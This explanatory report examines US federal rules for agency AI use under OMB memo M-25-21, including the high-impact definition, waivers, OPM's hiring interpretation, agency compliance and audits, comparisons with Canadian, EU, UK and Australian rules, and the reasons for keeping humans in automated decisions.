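# Government rules for AI use: where humans must stay, how much testing is enough, and how to limit the harm of failures

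## What are government AI use rules, and which decisions do they leave to agencies?

Government AI use rules are a government's instructions to its own departments and agencies on how they may use artificial intelligence. They cover, for example, who must approve a system, how staff must test it, and what people can do when an AI-assisted decision goes against them. Canada adopted one of the first sets in 2019, and the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia have since written their own. US federal agencies disclosed about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, nearly 70% more than a year earlier, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Some of that growth comes from changes in what agencies count. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, largely because it began to include research projects. The federal count excludes the Defense Department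 and the intelligence agencies.

The main US text is the memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which officials know by its number, M-25-21. It comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies spend and operate.

### The government's own use, and everyone else's

A government can regulate the companies that build and sell AI, and it can also act as an employer by telling its own staff how they may use it. OMB's memorandum M-25-21 does the second. It applies when the Social Security Administration uses software on a claim for public disability benefits, but not when a private insurer uses similar software to reject a disability policy. OMB gives the example of an agency that examines an AI tool to find out whether the tool breaks the law. The memorandum doesn't cover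 that examination, but it would apply if the agency used the same tool to investigate someone else.

Vendors who sell AI to the government are bound by their contracts, and Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) points out that binding them usually requires provisions in the federal purchasing rules. Members of the public cannot enforce M-25-21 directly, since OMB wrote that it "does not create rights or obligations for the public". Someone who loses a benefit has to rely on statutes and the program's ordinary appeals.

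### One disability claim, from intake to appeal

When a warehouse worker with heart failure applies for disability benefits, the claim is one of about 2.2 million that the Social Security Administration receives each year. Field offices pass these claims to state offices, where examiners make the first decision. A claimant who loses can ask the state office to reconsider, then appeal to an administrative law judge, and then to the agency's Appeals Council. IBTimes UK's *Social Security Disability Backlog Grew by 58,000* (2026) reports that 911,000 first claims were awaiting a decision on September 30, 2026, and that the average wait was 185 days.

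The worker may soon deal with AI before dealing with any official. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to build America.gov, a site where people can ask questions in plain language and, where the technology and the law allow, complete transactions. According to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026), the order covers services that people can apply for online and that have more than 100,000 users a year, with some exceptions. Disability claims seem to qualify. A wrong answer at this stage could persuade the worker not to apply, leaving no denial to appeal.

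Next, the agency uses a predictive model to score new applications and find those where approval is very likely and the medical evidence is easy to get. The Social Security Administration (2024) builds the scores from the past application forms of millions of people. Staff then move the flagged claims forward. Workers with low scores are not rejected but stay in the ordinary queue, so a worker who gets a low score by mistake waits for months.

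The examiner then has to read the file. The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025), written by an expert task force, notes that one person's medical records can exceed 1,000 pages, that about 80% of them have no standard structure, and that by one estimate half of the evidence repeats earlier visits. Some state examiners therefore use a tool called IMAGEN, which organizes the records and highlights key evidence. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes federal support for improving it. The examiner still makes the decision, but if the tool misses the one heart scan that proves the case, the examiner may never see it.

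The agency has also told the task force that it might use generative AI, software that produces text, to help write the decisions themselves. At the hearing stage, it already uses algorithms to group cases so that staff can specialize, and a program called Insight to check judges' draft opinions for weaknesses and inconsistencies. Insight reverses the usual arrangement, in which software writes the draft and a human checks it.

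An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as changing a record or sending a payment, as well as giving advice. The Department of Veterans Affairs already has agents collecting patient information at its contact center, and the IRS, the tax service, uses them to process requests in offices including its Office of Appeals, according to ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026). An executive at Salesforce, which supplies the IRS's AI agents, said they will not pay out funds or make final decisions. In the worker's case, an agent with limited powers might ask a hospital for missing records, while one with broader powers might stop the payments after a periodic review.

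### Where the person stands, and what happens on failure

People who write about oversight often classify systems by the human's role. With a *human in the loop*, a person approves or changes each output before it takes effect. For example, software drafts a denial letter, and an examiner accepts or rewrites it before it goes to the worker. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. For example, software reorders the queue all day while a supervisor watches the totals and can reverse a change. With a *human out of the loop*, nobody is in a position to intervene before the output takes effect. An example would be an overnight program that ended payments without any official looking at it until a claimant complained. OMB uses none of these phrases in M-25-21 and refers more loosely to "human oversight, intervention, and accountability".

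A *fail-safe* is a mechanism that puts a system into a low-harm condition when it fails. If the records tool cannot read a file, the whole file goes to an examiner. If the payment program crashes, payments continue. Choosing the least harmful condition requires a judgment about the program. A worker can lose their home if a payment is stopped by mistake, whereas continuing one by mistake costs the Treasury some money.

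*Failure severity* is how much harm a failure does, which depends on how many people it affects, how badly, for how long, and whether the harm can be undone. One missed scan in one file harms one person, perhaps until the appeal. A software update that hides all heart scans in every state repeats that mistake for many more people, and some of the harm may be permanent, since back pay a year later does not undo an eviction.

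Finally, *general-purpose AI* means AI built on large language models that people can tell in words to do almost any task. The scoring model does one thing, but an examiner could ask a general-purpose assistant to summarize the worker's file, translate a letter and draft the denial. The General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's shared technology, launched a platform in August 2025 to spread such tools across agencies.

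### From M-24-10 to M-25-21

A 2020 executive order from Trump's first term set out principles for federal AI and had agencies list their uses. Binding safeguards came in March 2024, under President Biden, when the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10). It gave agencies until December 1 of that year to comply or stop using the AI in question. Trump revoked the Biden executive order behind M-24-10 when he returned to office in January 2025. On April 3, 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, which gave agencies 365 days to put the safeguards in place.

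The new OMB memorandum keeps much of the earlier one. Agencies still have Chief AI Officers and public inventories of AI uses. The safeguards still depend on whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a consequential decision, although OMB merged the categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one, "high-impact AI". Chief AI Officers can still waive a safeguard. Both memoranda allow a waiver if compliance would raise overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and both tell agencies to publish summaries of their waivers. Langevin's *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026) is therefore wrong to call the new waiver standard more permissive, and Brookings is wrong to present public disclosure of waivers as new.

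Under M-24-10, the agency would have had to tell the worker if AI output was a principal basis for the denial. It would also have had to offer a human alternative to the AI where practicable, publish a plain-language account of the system, and check whether the system performed much worse for some demographic groups than for others. OMB dropped all four as separate duties in M-25-21, though agencies must still record possible effects on civil rights.

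OMB also loosened some of the requirements it kept. In 2024, agencies had to identify the decisions that AI could not make without additional human oversight, and provide a fail-safe wherever immediate human intervention was impracticable. The 2025 text requires the fail-safe only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". The 2024 text also required agencies to train staff against automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. The 2025 text omits the term. A new exemption covers small, short pilot programs that the Chief AI Officer certifies.

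Brookings found the continuity between the two memoranda "more striking than the change", which is true of the offices and the paperwork. Langevin sees a move from precaution toward weighing benefits against risks. That is closer to what changed for claimants, because most of what was removed was what they could have seen or asked for.

M-25-21 is still in force. The White House list of OMB memoranda, which runs to late June 2026, contains no replacement, and in August the government's personnel office issued a hiring memo under M-25-21. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the memo told agencies that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably does not need the extra safeguards. Since September 29, 2026, federal agencies have been under orders to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI, so current documents may use the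 new term. The Social Security Administration's *Super intelligence at Social Security*, for example, describes an "SI compliance plan" under M-25-21.

### The seven minimum practices

For high-impact AI, OMB requires every covered agency to do the following:

1. Test the system before deployment and prepare plans to reduce its risks.
2. Complete an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects, with comments from an independent reviewer inside the agency and the signature of the official who accepts the risk.
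3. Monitor the system in use for falling performance, harmful effects and changes in its surroundings.
4. Train the people who operate it, periodically and on that particular system, to interpret its output and act on it.
5. Provide human oversight, intervention and accountability that suit the use, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give people whom an AI-enabled decision affects a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
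7. Offer users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate, and take the comments into account.

An agency that cannot comply and has no waiver must safely stop that use of AI. Intelligence agencies are exempt from all seven practices, and the memorandum does not cover AI that is part of a national security system.

### Four other governments

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since 2019, binds federal departments. Before launching a system, a department completes a long questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four impact levels. Requirements increase with the level, and at the upper two a human must make the final decision. OMB, by contrast, lets each agency decide when to require this.

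The UK's AI Playbook, which the Government Digital Service published in February 2025, gives civil servants ten principles, including keeping meaningful human control at the right stages. The playbook is advice and creates no duties of its own, but departments are still subject to data protection law, which limits some automated decisions.

The EU AI Act is legislation, and the only one of these texts that covers private companies as well as public bodies. It binds both suppliers and users of AI systems. Systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits count as high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems have not started, because a 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits and policing, and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National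 Law Review, July 2026).

Australia's Policy for the responsible use of AI in government took effect in September 2024 and is mandatory for most central government bodies, apart from defense and intelligence. The first version required them to name accountable officials and publish statements about their AI use. A second version, from December 2025, added impact assessments for individual uses.

### Three decisions, and how they interact

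M-25-21 leaves three hard decisions to the agency that runs the system. The agency must decide where a human stays in the process, because OMB asks only for oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases". It must decide how much testing is enough, because OMB sets no number of cases or pass mark. It must also decide how much harm a failure may do before someone stops the system, because OMB asks for an "appropriate" fail-safe but sets no *severity limit*, meaning a ceiling on harm that the agency fixes in advance.

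An agency that makes these choices separately will probably get at least one of them wrong. Suppose a records tool like the one in the worker's case drops a decisive document from 1% of files, and the agency, unaware of this, tests it on 100 old claims. The test has more than a one-in-three chance of showing no errors, and if it shows none, the agency may put the tool into every state office. At 2.2 million claims a year, if appeals take two months to reveal the fault, the tool will have processed about 360,000 files by then and dropped a decisive document from about 3,600 of them.

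The agency could have tested 1,000 old claims, which would almost certainly have exposed the fault. It could have kept the small test and told examiners to read the original records as well. If they had caught half of the omissions, about 1,800 people would still have been affected, and the agency would have lost much of the time the tool was meant to save. Or it could have kept the small test and paused the tool after 500 claims to check the results, which would have reduced the expected number of people affected to five.

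## Which AI uses trigger the safeguards, and do agencies apply them?

Agencies must apply the seven minimum practices only to high-impact AI. The agency that wants to use a tool decides whether that tool is high-impact, and it doesn't need outside approval.

### The definition

Under M-25-21, a program's impact matters only if the program counts as AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) excludes software that only follows rules people have written, so the memo would not cover a fixed formula even if it wrongly ended thousands of benefit payments. Simple statistical models do count, such as the model that scores new disability claims.

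The definition of high-impact AI then has two halves. The AI's output must serve as "a principal basis" for a decision or action, and that decision or action must have a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on at least one of six interests:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
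- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including valuable property and sensitive or classified information

The part of the definition about effects is broad. Its four adjectives are alternatives, so a significant effect is enough even if it has no legal force, and a denied benefit or a lost job clearly qualifies. Disagreements therefore tend to be about the meaning of "principal basis", which OMB never defines.

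The wording of M-25-21 supports both a broad and a narrow reading of which AI uses are high-impact. OMB wrote "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis", which implies that a decision can have more than one. It also wrote that AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so an agency cannot avoid the label just because an official signs the decision. But a footnote says that AI can be part of the process behind a high-impact decision without its output being a principal basis for that decision.

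These passages don't clearly settle how to classify the records tool from the disability case. The examiner makes the decision and justifies it with the medical file, which suggests that the tool is only an aid. But if the examiner reads only the pages that the tool highlighted, the tool determines which evidence the examiner considers. OMB's own account of how AI creates risk covers systems that "merely" inform a decision, and even systems that silently fail to act. The definition of high-impact AI is narrower, so it leaves out tools that shape decisions without being their main basis.

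Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to say whether an AI output is a principal basis for a decision, because AI usually works by informing a person. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution called the definition "extremely narrow". Officials could answer Friedler's question quickly, but the answer would be yes for many harmless tools, such as a search engine that an examiner uses to look up a regulation.

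### Determinations, pilots and waivers

OMB presumes that AI is high-impact in 15 categories of use, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals who seek entry, judging eligibility for benefits, detecting fraud against government services, and screening job applicants. Translation also counts if it directly informs an agency decision.

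An agency can rebut the presumption by having the responsible official explain in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer why the use does not meet the definition. This document, called a determination, exempts the use from all seven practices. The Chief AI Officer can reverse it at any time, OMB can ask to see it, and the agency must publish a summary with the reason.

Pilot programs have their own exemption, with four conditions:

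1. The pilot is limited in scale and duration.
2. The Chief AI Officer certifies it, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
3. People who may interact with the AI can opt in and out "when possible", with enough notice to make an informed choice.
4. The agency applies the minimum practices "where practicable".

The last two conditions depend on circumstances, and OMB sets no numeric limit for the first. A pilot in one small field office and a pilot in ten states could both count as limited. Someone whose claim goes through a pilot may therefore have fewer protections than someone whose claim goes through the finished system, even though the agency knows least about how the system fails during the pilot.

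A waiver lifts one or more practices from a system that is still high-impact. The Chief AI Officer must personally issue it, based on a written risk assessment of that system, report it to OMB within 30 days and certify each year that it is still valid. A determination that a system is not high-impact takes much less work, gives more relief and needs no yearly certification. An agency that wants to avoid a burdensome practice therefore has a strong incentive to argue that the tool was never high-impact.

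The record fits that expectation. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) reviewed 20 agency compliance plans. All but three dealt with waivers, usually with a process for granting them, and none recorded an approval. In the 2025 inventory, by contrast, agencies listed 110 uses as not high-impact even though they fell within the categories presumed to be. Wirtschafter found that the reason given for many of these uses was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

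### Hiring: when a human's review removes the label

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, has given the most detailed official interpretation of "principal basis." Its August 27 memo to agency heads, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), reviews common uses of AI in hiring and concludes that most are generally not high-impact.

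OPM's motive is to speed up hiring. The administration wants agencies to hire within an average of 80 days, down from the current 87. *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, by OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, blames incentives for the reluctance to use AI in hiring. An HR employee who tries an AI tool risks accusations of misuse, while other parts of the agency benefit from faster hiring. Without clear policy, Starr writes, "many people freeze", and agencies had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

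OPM argues that an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision, in the legal sense, if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the AI's work. Human oversight alone does not exempt a tool, OPM adds. The exemption applies because the official's review gives the decision its own justification. Starr's example is a check of minimum qualifications, where the job requirements and the résumé determine the result. AI that highlights the relevant lines of the résumé supports the decision without becoming its basis, as long as the official considers the whole package.

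OPM sets conditions for using AI in résumé screening. The tool finds and summarizes the applicant's documents and identifies which ones support each conclusion. The official then reviews the entire package, justifies the decision from the underlying record, and would have reached the same result from the source documents alone. The agency must also check the tool's accuracy by sampling, especially for decisions that would remove someone from consideration.

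OPM says an agency must still treat a tool as high-impact, and apply all the minimum practices, if officials "in practice ratify" its output without looking at the record. The same holds if an official rejects an applicant and the recorded reason merely restates the one the AI wrote.

AI that scores or ranks candidates is treated similarly, but the condition is softer. Each score must be traceable to the job's *crediting plan* (the agency's scoring guide) and to the applicant's own answers, so that an official can confirm it. But OPM lets the official review how the tool arrived at the score "in summary form". If nobody can trace the score, the tool is probably a principal basis for the decision even when a human certifies the result.

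Other laws still apply when a tool is found not to be high-impact. Agencies must still verify that AI-assisted ranking applies veterans' preference correctly, that applicants with disabilities can get accommodations, and that people found ineligible can ask for reconsideration. OPM's memo does not bind agencies. OPM wrote it in consultation with OMB but describes the assessments as its own views and states that M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict.

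Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, welcomed the clear instructions but objected to the main conclusion. Anex-Ries told FedScoop that a tool "can have a really significant impact on an outcome" without counting as high-impact. Anex-Ries was most struck by the example of AI that assesses and summarizes candidates and makes recommendations about them, since its output will very likely influence who gets the job. CDT wants agencies to apply the safeguards to such tools rather than give the tools up, and OPM reminds agencies that the high-impact label "is not a prohibition on adoption".

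OPM has a partial answer, because it would put the label back on any tool whose output officials simply accept. But such cases may go unnoticed, because an agency that removes the label also stops monitoring the system in use and training its operators, the practices most likely to reveal that officials have stopped reading the files. Experiments discussed later in the report show that reviewers often accept the machine's output. OPM's model form for determinations provides for a second look if audits show that the review isn't working, but agencies don't have to use the form.

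The conditions also reduce the time savings that OPM hopes for. If 900 people apply for a job and an official needs ten minutes to read each full package, the reading takes 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks. A tool that qualifies for the exemption cannot remove much of that time. An official who reads less would save more time, but the tool would then be more likely to count as high-impact.

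### Thresholds based on the consequences

Canadian departments start by considering how a decision could affect a person. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment in an administrative decision, including software that only follows written rules. The directive still applies if a department shows that the official had their own reasons for the decision.

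The Algorithmic Impact Assessment questionnaire then produces a score. Answers add points for risk, depending on such things as the data the system uses, the vulnerability of the people affected, whether the system replaces human judgment, how long the effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. The score as a percentage of the maximum gives the impact level:

| Level | Score | Typical effects of the decision |
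|---|---|---|
| I | up to 25% | Little or no impact, reversible and brief |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate impact, probably reversible and short-term |
| III | 51–75% | High impact, difficult to reverse and ongoing |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high impact, irreversible and perpetual |

The human's role is only one of many answers that count toward the risk score. Departments can also earn credit for precautions, such as consulting experts or checking data for bias, and a department that earns at least 80% of the available credit gets a 15% reduction in its score. For example, a system that scores 55% would be at Level III, where a human must make the final decision. The reduction moves it to Level II, where the directive allows full automation, even though the effects on the person are the same.

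The EU AI Act classifies systems mainly by purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes benefit decisions and AI that employers use to filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The Act also has an exemption similar to the American one. A supplier can argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it does not materially influence decisions. For example, it may only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human's assessment. The supplier must document that argument.

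Even so, the EU's exemption is harder to get. A tool can materially influence a decision without being a principal basis for it, and the exemption is not available to systems that profile people, meaning they use personal data to evaluate things such as performance at work. Elsewhere in the Act, an amendment agreed this year makes some allowance for assistive tools. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), it clarifies that assistive functions in products do not automatically count as high-risk "safety components" if they have no effect on safety.

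### One résumé tool under three sets of rules

Suppose the agency with 900 applicants buys a tool that compares each application with the job's minimum qualifications. The tool recommends rejecting 600 people and writes a short reason for each. In the agency's Denver office, a specialist reads the full application behind every recommendation and records a reason that cites the applicant's documents. In its Atlanta office, a specialist skims the tool's reasons and copies them into the file.

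Under OPM's reading of M-25-21, the Denver office can document that the tool is not high-impact and skip the minimum practices. The Atlanta office is using high-impact AI, so it must follow all seven. Denver's use could also become high-impact during a busy month, without any change to the software or the paperwork.

Canada's directive would cover both offices. The tool would probably be rated Level II, since a rejected applicant loses one opportunity for some months and can apply for other jobs, though a high score for replacing human judgment might raise it to Level III. At Level II, Canada would let the tool reject applicants without a human decision, provided the department met that level's other requirements, such as having an expert review the system. The American rules drop the other safeguards because they rely on a human to read carefully.

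Under the EU AI Act, both offices would be using a high-risk system, because the tool evaluates people from their personal data. From December 2027, the supplier will have to design such a system so that people can oversee it. Employers will have to assign competent staff to oversee the system and tell candidates that they use it.

The Canadian and European approaches are easier to check. An auditor can learn from a description of a tool that it rejects applicants, but to learn whether an official really judged each case, the auditor has to compare decisions with the record or watch people work. However, consequence-based rules also catch tools that make little difference, which is the kind of overcaution OPM set out to fix. The American approach can instead exempt tools that need testing. That seems worse to me for applicants, because a wrongly exempted tool can reject qualified people for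 months before anyone looks, while an unnecessary test takes the agency some time.

### The deadline of April 3, 2026

When M-25-21's 365-day deadline passed, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done about the minimum practices. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes a mix of compliance, relabeling and silence.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had the most to do, reporting on the practices for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help clinicians review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also retired four other uses or returned them to development, which ended the duty to comply. In its inventory, the VA filled in the nine safeguard fields that OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) prescribes. Most are multiple-choice, so the answers record that the VA has a fail-safe or an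 appeal process but not how well it works. Agencies have to complete these fields only for fully deployed high-impact uses, not for pilots or tools in development.

Other agencies had fewer high-impact tools but still had not finished applying the safeguards. NASA told FedScoop that its single high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the monitoring as unfinished and the independent review as not done. The State Department had two high-impact uses left after retiring a third, and its inventory gave no information about an appeal process for either. The Labor Department said it had paused or stopped everything that fell short. Its inventory showed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents.

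Agencies removed some uses from the high-impact category instead. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) changed the label on an AI records management system from high-impact to not high-impact, and its one deployed use that kept the label did not yet meet all the requirements. The Energy Department made the same change to two Microsoft products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot for Microsoft 365 and Copilot Studio, and did not answer FedScoop's request for comment. Those changes may well be right, because drafting emails with an office assistant involves no decisions about anyone's rights. But the same assistant could be used to summarize a disciplinary file, and a single label for the product does not distinguish between the two tasks.

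The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security (DHS), and Health and Human Services neither replied nor posted updated inventories. DHS mattered most of these, because its agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by matching their faces against a database. A partial shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days. In July, FedScoop reported that DHS had more than 50 high-impact uses in various stages of deployment. Anex-Ries asked what had been happening between April and July with the uses for which DHS had earlier given no information about safeguards. DHS should have switched off any that lacked the minimum practices.

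Waivers remained rare. The one FedScoop found exempts a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned from the requirement of an independent review. The Energy Department had labeled the tool as not high-impact, so the tool did not need a waiver.

### What the inventories can show

Government Executive (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses among the roughly 3,600 in the 2025 inventory, or about 12%, and 215 of them belonged to the VA. In 2024, about 16% of uses were in the older categories of rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI, according to FedScoop. Although the definition also narrowed, much of the drop comes from NASA's decision to list hundreds of research projects. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%. The number of uses that agencies placed in the protected categories rose from roughly 340 to 445.

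The totals are also incomplete. OMB lets agencies report 20 kinds of everyday use collectively, including drafting documents and summarizing long reports, unless a particular use is high-impact. Agencies can also withhold uses from the public version for legal reasons such as privacy or law enforcement, but not to avoid embarrassment.

Agencies also differ in which uses they label high-impact. The VA lists "Summarization of Clinical Data" and a call-center voice bot as high-impact, according to Government Executive, while OPM considers summaries of job applications generally not high-impact. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has the largest inventory of AI uses but reports very few as high-impact. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* found that the scale and pace of adoption vary significantly between agencies, but that cannot explain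 why HHS, with so many uses, finds so few that affect health or benefits. Part of the gap probably comes from how strictly each agency interprets "principal basis".

OMB has not settled the matter since. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a December memorandum on buying large language models, does not change the definition of high-impact AI. By early December 2026, OMB had not published a 2026 inventory. A change could still come through a new legal definition of AI. The September order that introduced the term "super intelligence" gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a statutory definition, which National Law Review notes may modify or replace the existing one for AI.

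### Audits after the deadline

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, have begun to check whether AI uses labeled high-impact have the required documentation. The inspector general for tax administration examined five deployed high-impact uses that help the IRS choose which work to take on. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that two had no documented impact assessment and that the IRS had assessed the other three under guidance older than M-25-21. Four of the five had no records of data quality tests. All five draw on a data warehouse whose internal web page warns staff not to use it in place of the source systems when making operational decisions.

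The IRS agreed to finish the assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline. IRS managers said that as of July they had received no guidance from the Treasury Department on how to carry out the memorandum. Five uses are a small sample, but the IRS had accepted the high-impact label for all of them, so the definition did not cause these failures.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) told the public in the spring that it had no high-impact AI uses. In September, its inspector general found that it had no process for identifying them, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*. The inspector general also pointed to a pilot that looks for fraud in pandemic loans and was missing from the SBA's inventory. The SBA had signed a $300,000 contract for the pilot with the data company Palantir in January.

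The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact. SBA managers disagreed, "even though the model would be potentially flagging loans as fraudulent", the inspector general wrote. OMB presumes that fraud detection is high-impact, so treating the pilot otherwise required a written determination. Using the exemption for pilots would have required the Chief AI Officer's certification. The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to create a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

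## Which decisions should keep a human, and for what reason?

M-25-21 requires human oversight that is "suitable" for each high-impact use, but OMB doesn't specify what the person should accomplish. An agency has to decide that before it can judge whether its oversight is suitable. The EDPS, the data protection watchdog for EU institutions, advises making oversight more formal and robust as the risk to people rises (EDPS, 2026). That advice helps an agency decide how much oversight to provide, but not what kind.

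Three American law professors, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles that lawmakers may have in mind when they put a person into an automated decision:

- *Corrective*: fixing errors, adapting the output to unusual circumstances, or countering bias
- *Resilience*: taking over or shutting the system down when it breaks
- *Justificatory*: giving reasons for the decision
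- *Dignitary*: showing respect for the person affected
- *Accountability*: carrying the liability or the blame
- *Stand-in*: proving that somebody did something about the risks of automation
- *Friction*: slowing the process down
- *"Warm body"*: keeping a job in existence
- *Interface*: helping people deal with the system

One person can fill several of these roles, and some of the roles have nothing to do with accuracy. A lawmaker may want a person involved even if decisions become slower or slightly worse. Crootof and her coauthors warn policymakers against assuming that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both, because the pair can also combine their weaknesses. They call this the MABA-MABA trap, after an old engineering phrase, "men are better at, machines are better at". They take no position on which decisions should go to people, and they admit that they generally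 can't agree with each other.

### Five reasons, and what each one requires

Government agencies have five main reasons to keep a person in a decision. The reason affects what that person has to do and how many cases need a person.

| Reason | What the person has to do | Which cases need a person |
|---|---|---|
| The law gives the decision to an official | Make the decision | Every case the law covers |
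| A person may know things the record lacks | Find the missing facts and correct the output | Cases with likely gaps, plus a random sample |
| The affected individual has a right to a hearing | Listen, with the power to change the result | Every case in which the individual asks |
| Someone must answer for the result | Approve the system, follow its results and be able to stop it | The system as a whole |
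| The rule calls for discretion | Weigh the circumstances and allow exceptions | Every case that might deserve an exception |

Some decisions need a human because the law requires one. Since 2015, US law has required the Social Security Administration to make every reasonable effort to have a qualified physician complete the medical part of a disability review before the first decision. Handing this step to software would probably break the law, even if the software were more accurate than the physicians. By contrast, Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for operating it. An agency's lawyers therefore need to read the program's statute before anyone compares the performance of people and machines.

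**Missing facts.** The warehouse worker's file may show a year without cardiology appointments, which looks like recovery, but the worker may have lost health insurance along with the job. A reviewer can correct this mistake only by finding out about the insurance, which isn't in the file. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. A physician who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions can adjust the estimate. This reason for keeping a human is weaker than it was in 2023, because AI agents can now also call a clinic or ask a claimant about a gap in treatment.

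A person can also catch mistakes the software makes with facts that are in the record, and checking a random sample of cases works well for this. Suppose a tool makes 10,000 recommendations a month and 4% are wrong. Officials who carefully check 500 at random should find about 20 errors, which may be enough to reveal a pattern that the agency can fix for everyone.

Those 500 checks don't give a hearing to a claimant among the other 9,500 who wants to explain why the file is wrong. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the government must offer welfare recipients a hearing before ending their payments. In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing afterward, partly because those decisions usually depend more on physicians' reports than on the credibility of witnesses. In both programs the recipient chooses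 whether to have a hearing, so a person doesn't need to look at every case, but the agency can't choose which claimants get to speak.

Crootof and her coauthors distinguish two versions of the argument from dignity. In the strong version, a human decision is itself a form of respect, so software can't replace it however well it performs. In the weaker version, the person matters because they do something useful, such as listening or making it possible to contest the decision. The weaker version is easier to apply, because an agency can check whether its hearing officers are free to depart from the software's finding. There is some evidence that the public cares about human involvement. A study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, which Crootof and her coauthors cite, found that decisions seemed less legitimate as AI's part in them grew, but that it mattered far more whether the data had been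 gathered for that decision.

**Accountability.** Ray Ramos, who led an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, describes a firefight in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). Snipers, a machine-gun team and radio intercepts all pointed to enemy fighters in the same place. Ramos authorized the platoon to fire, but the location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. He could accept the blame because he had the authority to hold fire.

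An official who signs 200 software recommendations a day has formal authority but hardly any time to use it. The researcher M.C. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because the person absorbs the blame and protects the system, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. After the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship in 2017 and ten sailors died, the Navy charged the captain with homicide. According to Crootof and her coauthors, a confusing new navigation system had contributed to the crash, and the Navy later committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version.

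The person accountable for a system needs the power to change or stop it, but doesn't have to review individual cases. Under M-25-21, the official who accepts the system's risk signs its impact assessment. Canada requires the head of the department to approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, to approve a Level IV system.

**Discretion.** Some rules tell officials to consider things that no formula lists. For example, the Social Security Administration can't recover an overpayment from a person who was not at fault if doing so would be "against equity and good conscience". If the agency replaced this test with a formula that forgave the debts of everyone below a certain income, a person just above the limit who had spent the money on a child's funeral would lose the individual judgment that the law promises. Courts in Britain and Canada can overturn a decision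 if an official who had discretion applied a fixed policy without considering an exception. Modern language models can discuss hardship fluently, so the argument for keeping a human here depends less on ability than on who has the right to make exceptions to the law.

Of the other roles on the professors' list, resilience is part of planning for failures. Friction can be useful when a short delay gives staff time to notice a fault in a batch of payments. The stand-in and warm-body roles may reassure the agency or protect its staff, but they don't by themselves help a claimant. The professors suspect that many people now in the loop are stand-ins.

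### What the rules reserve for people

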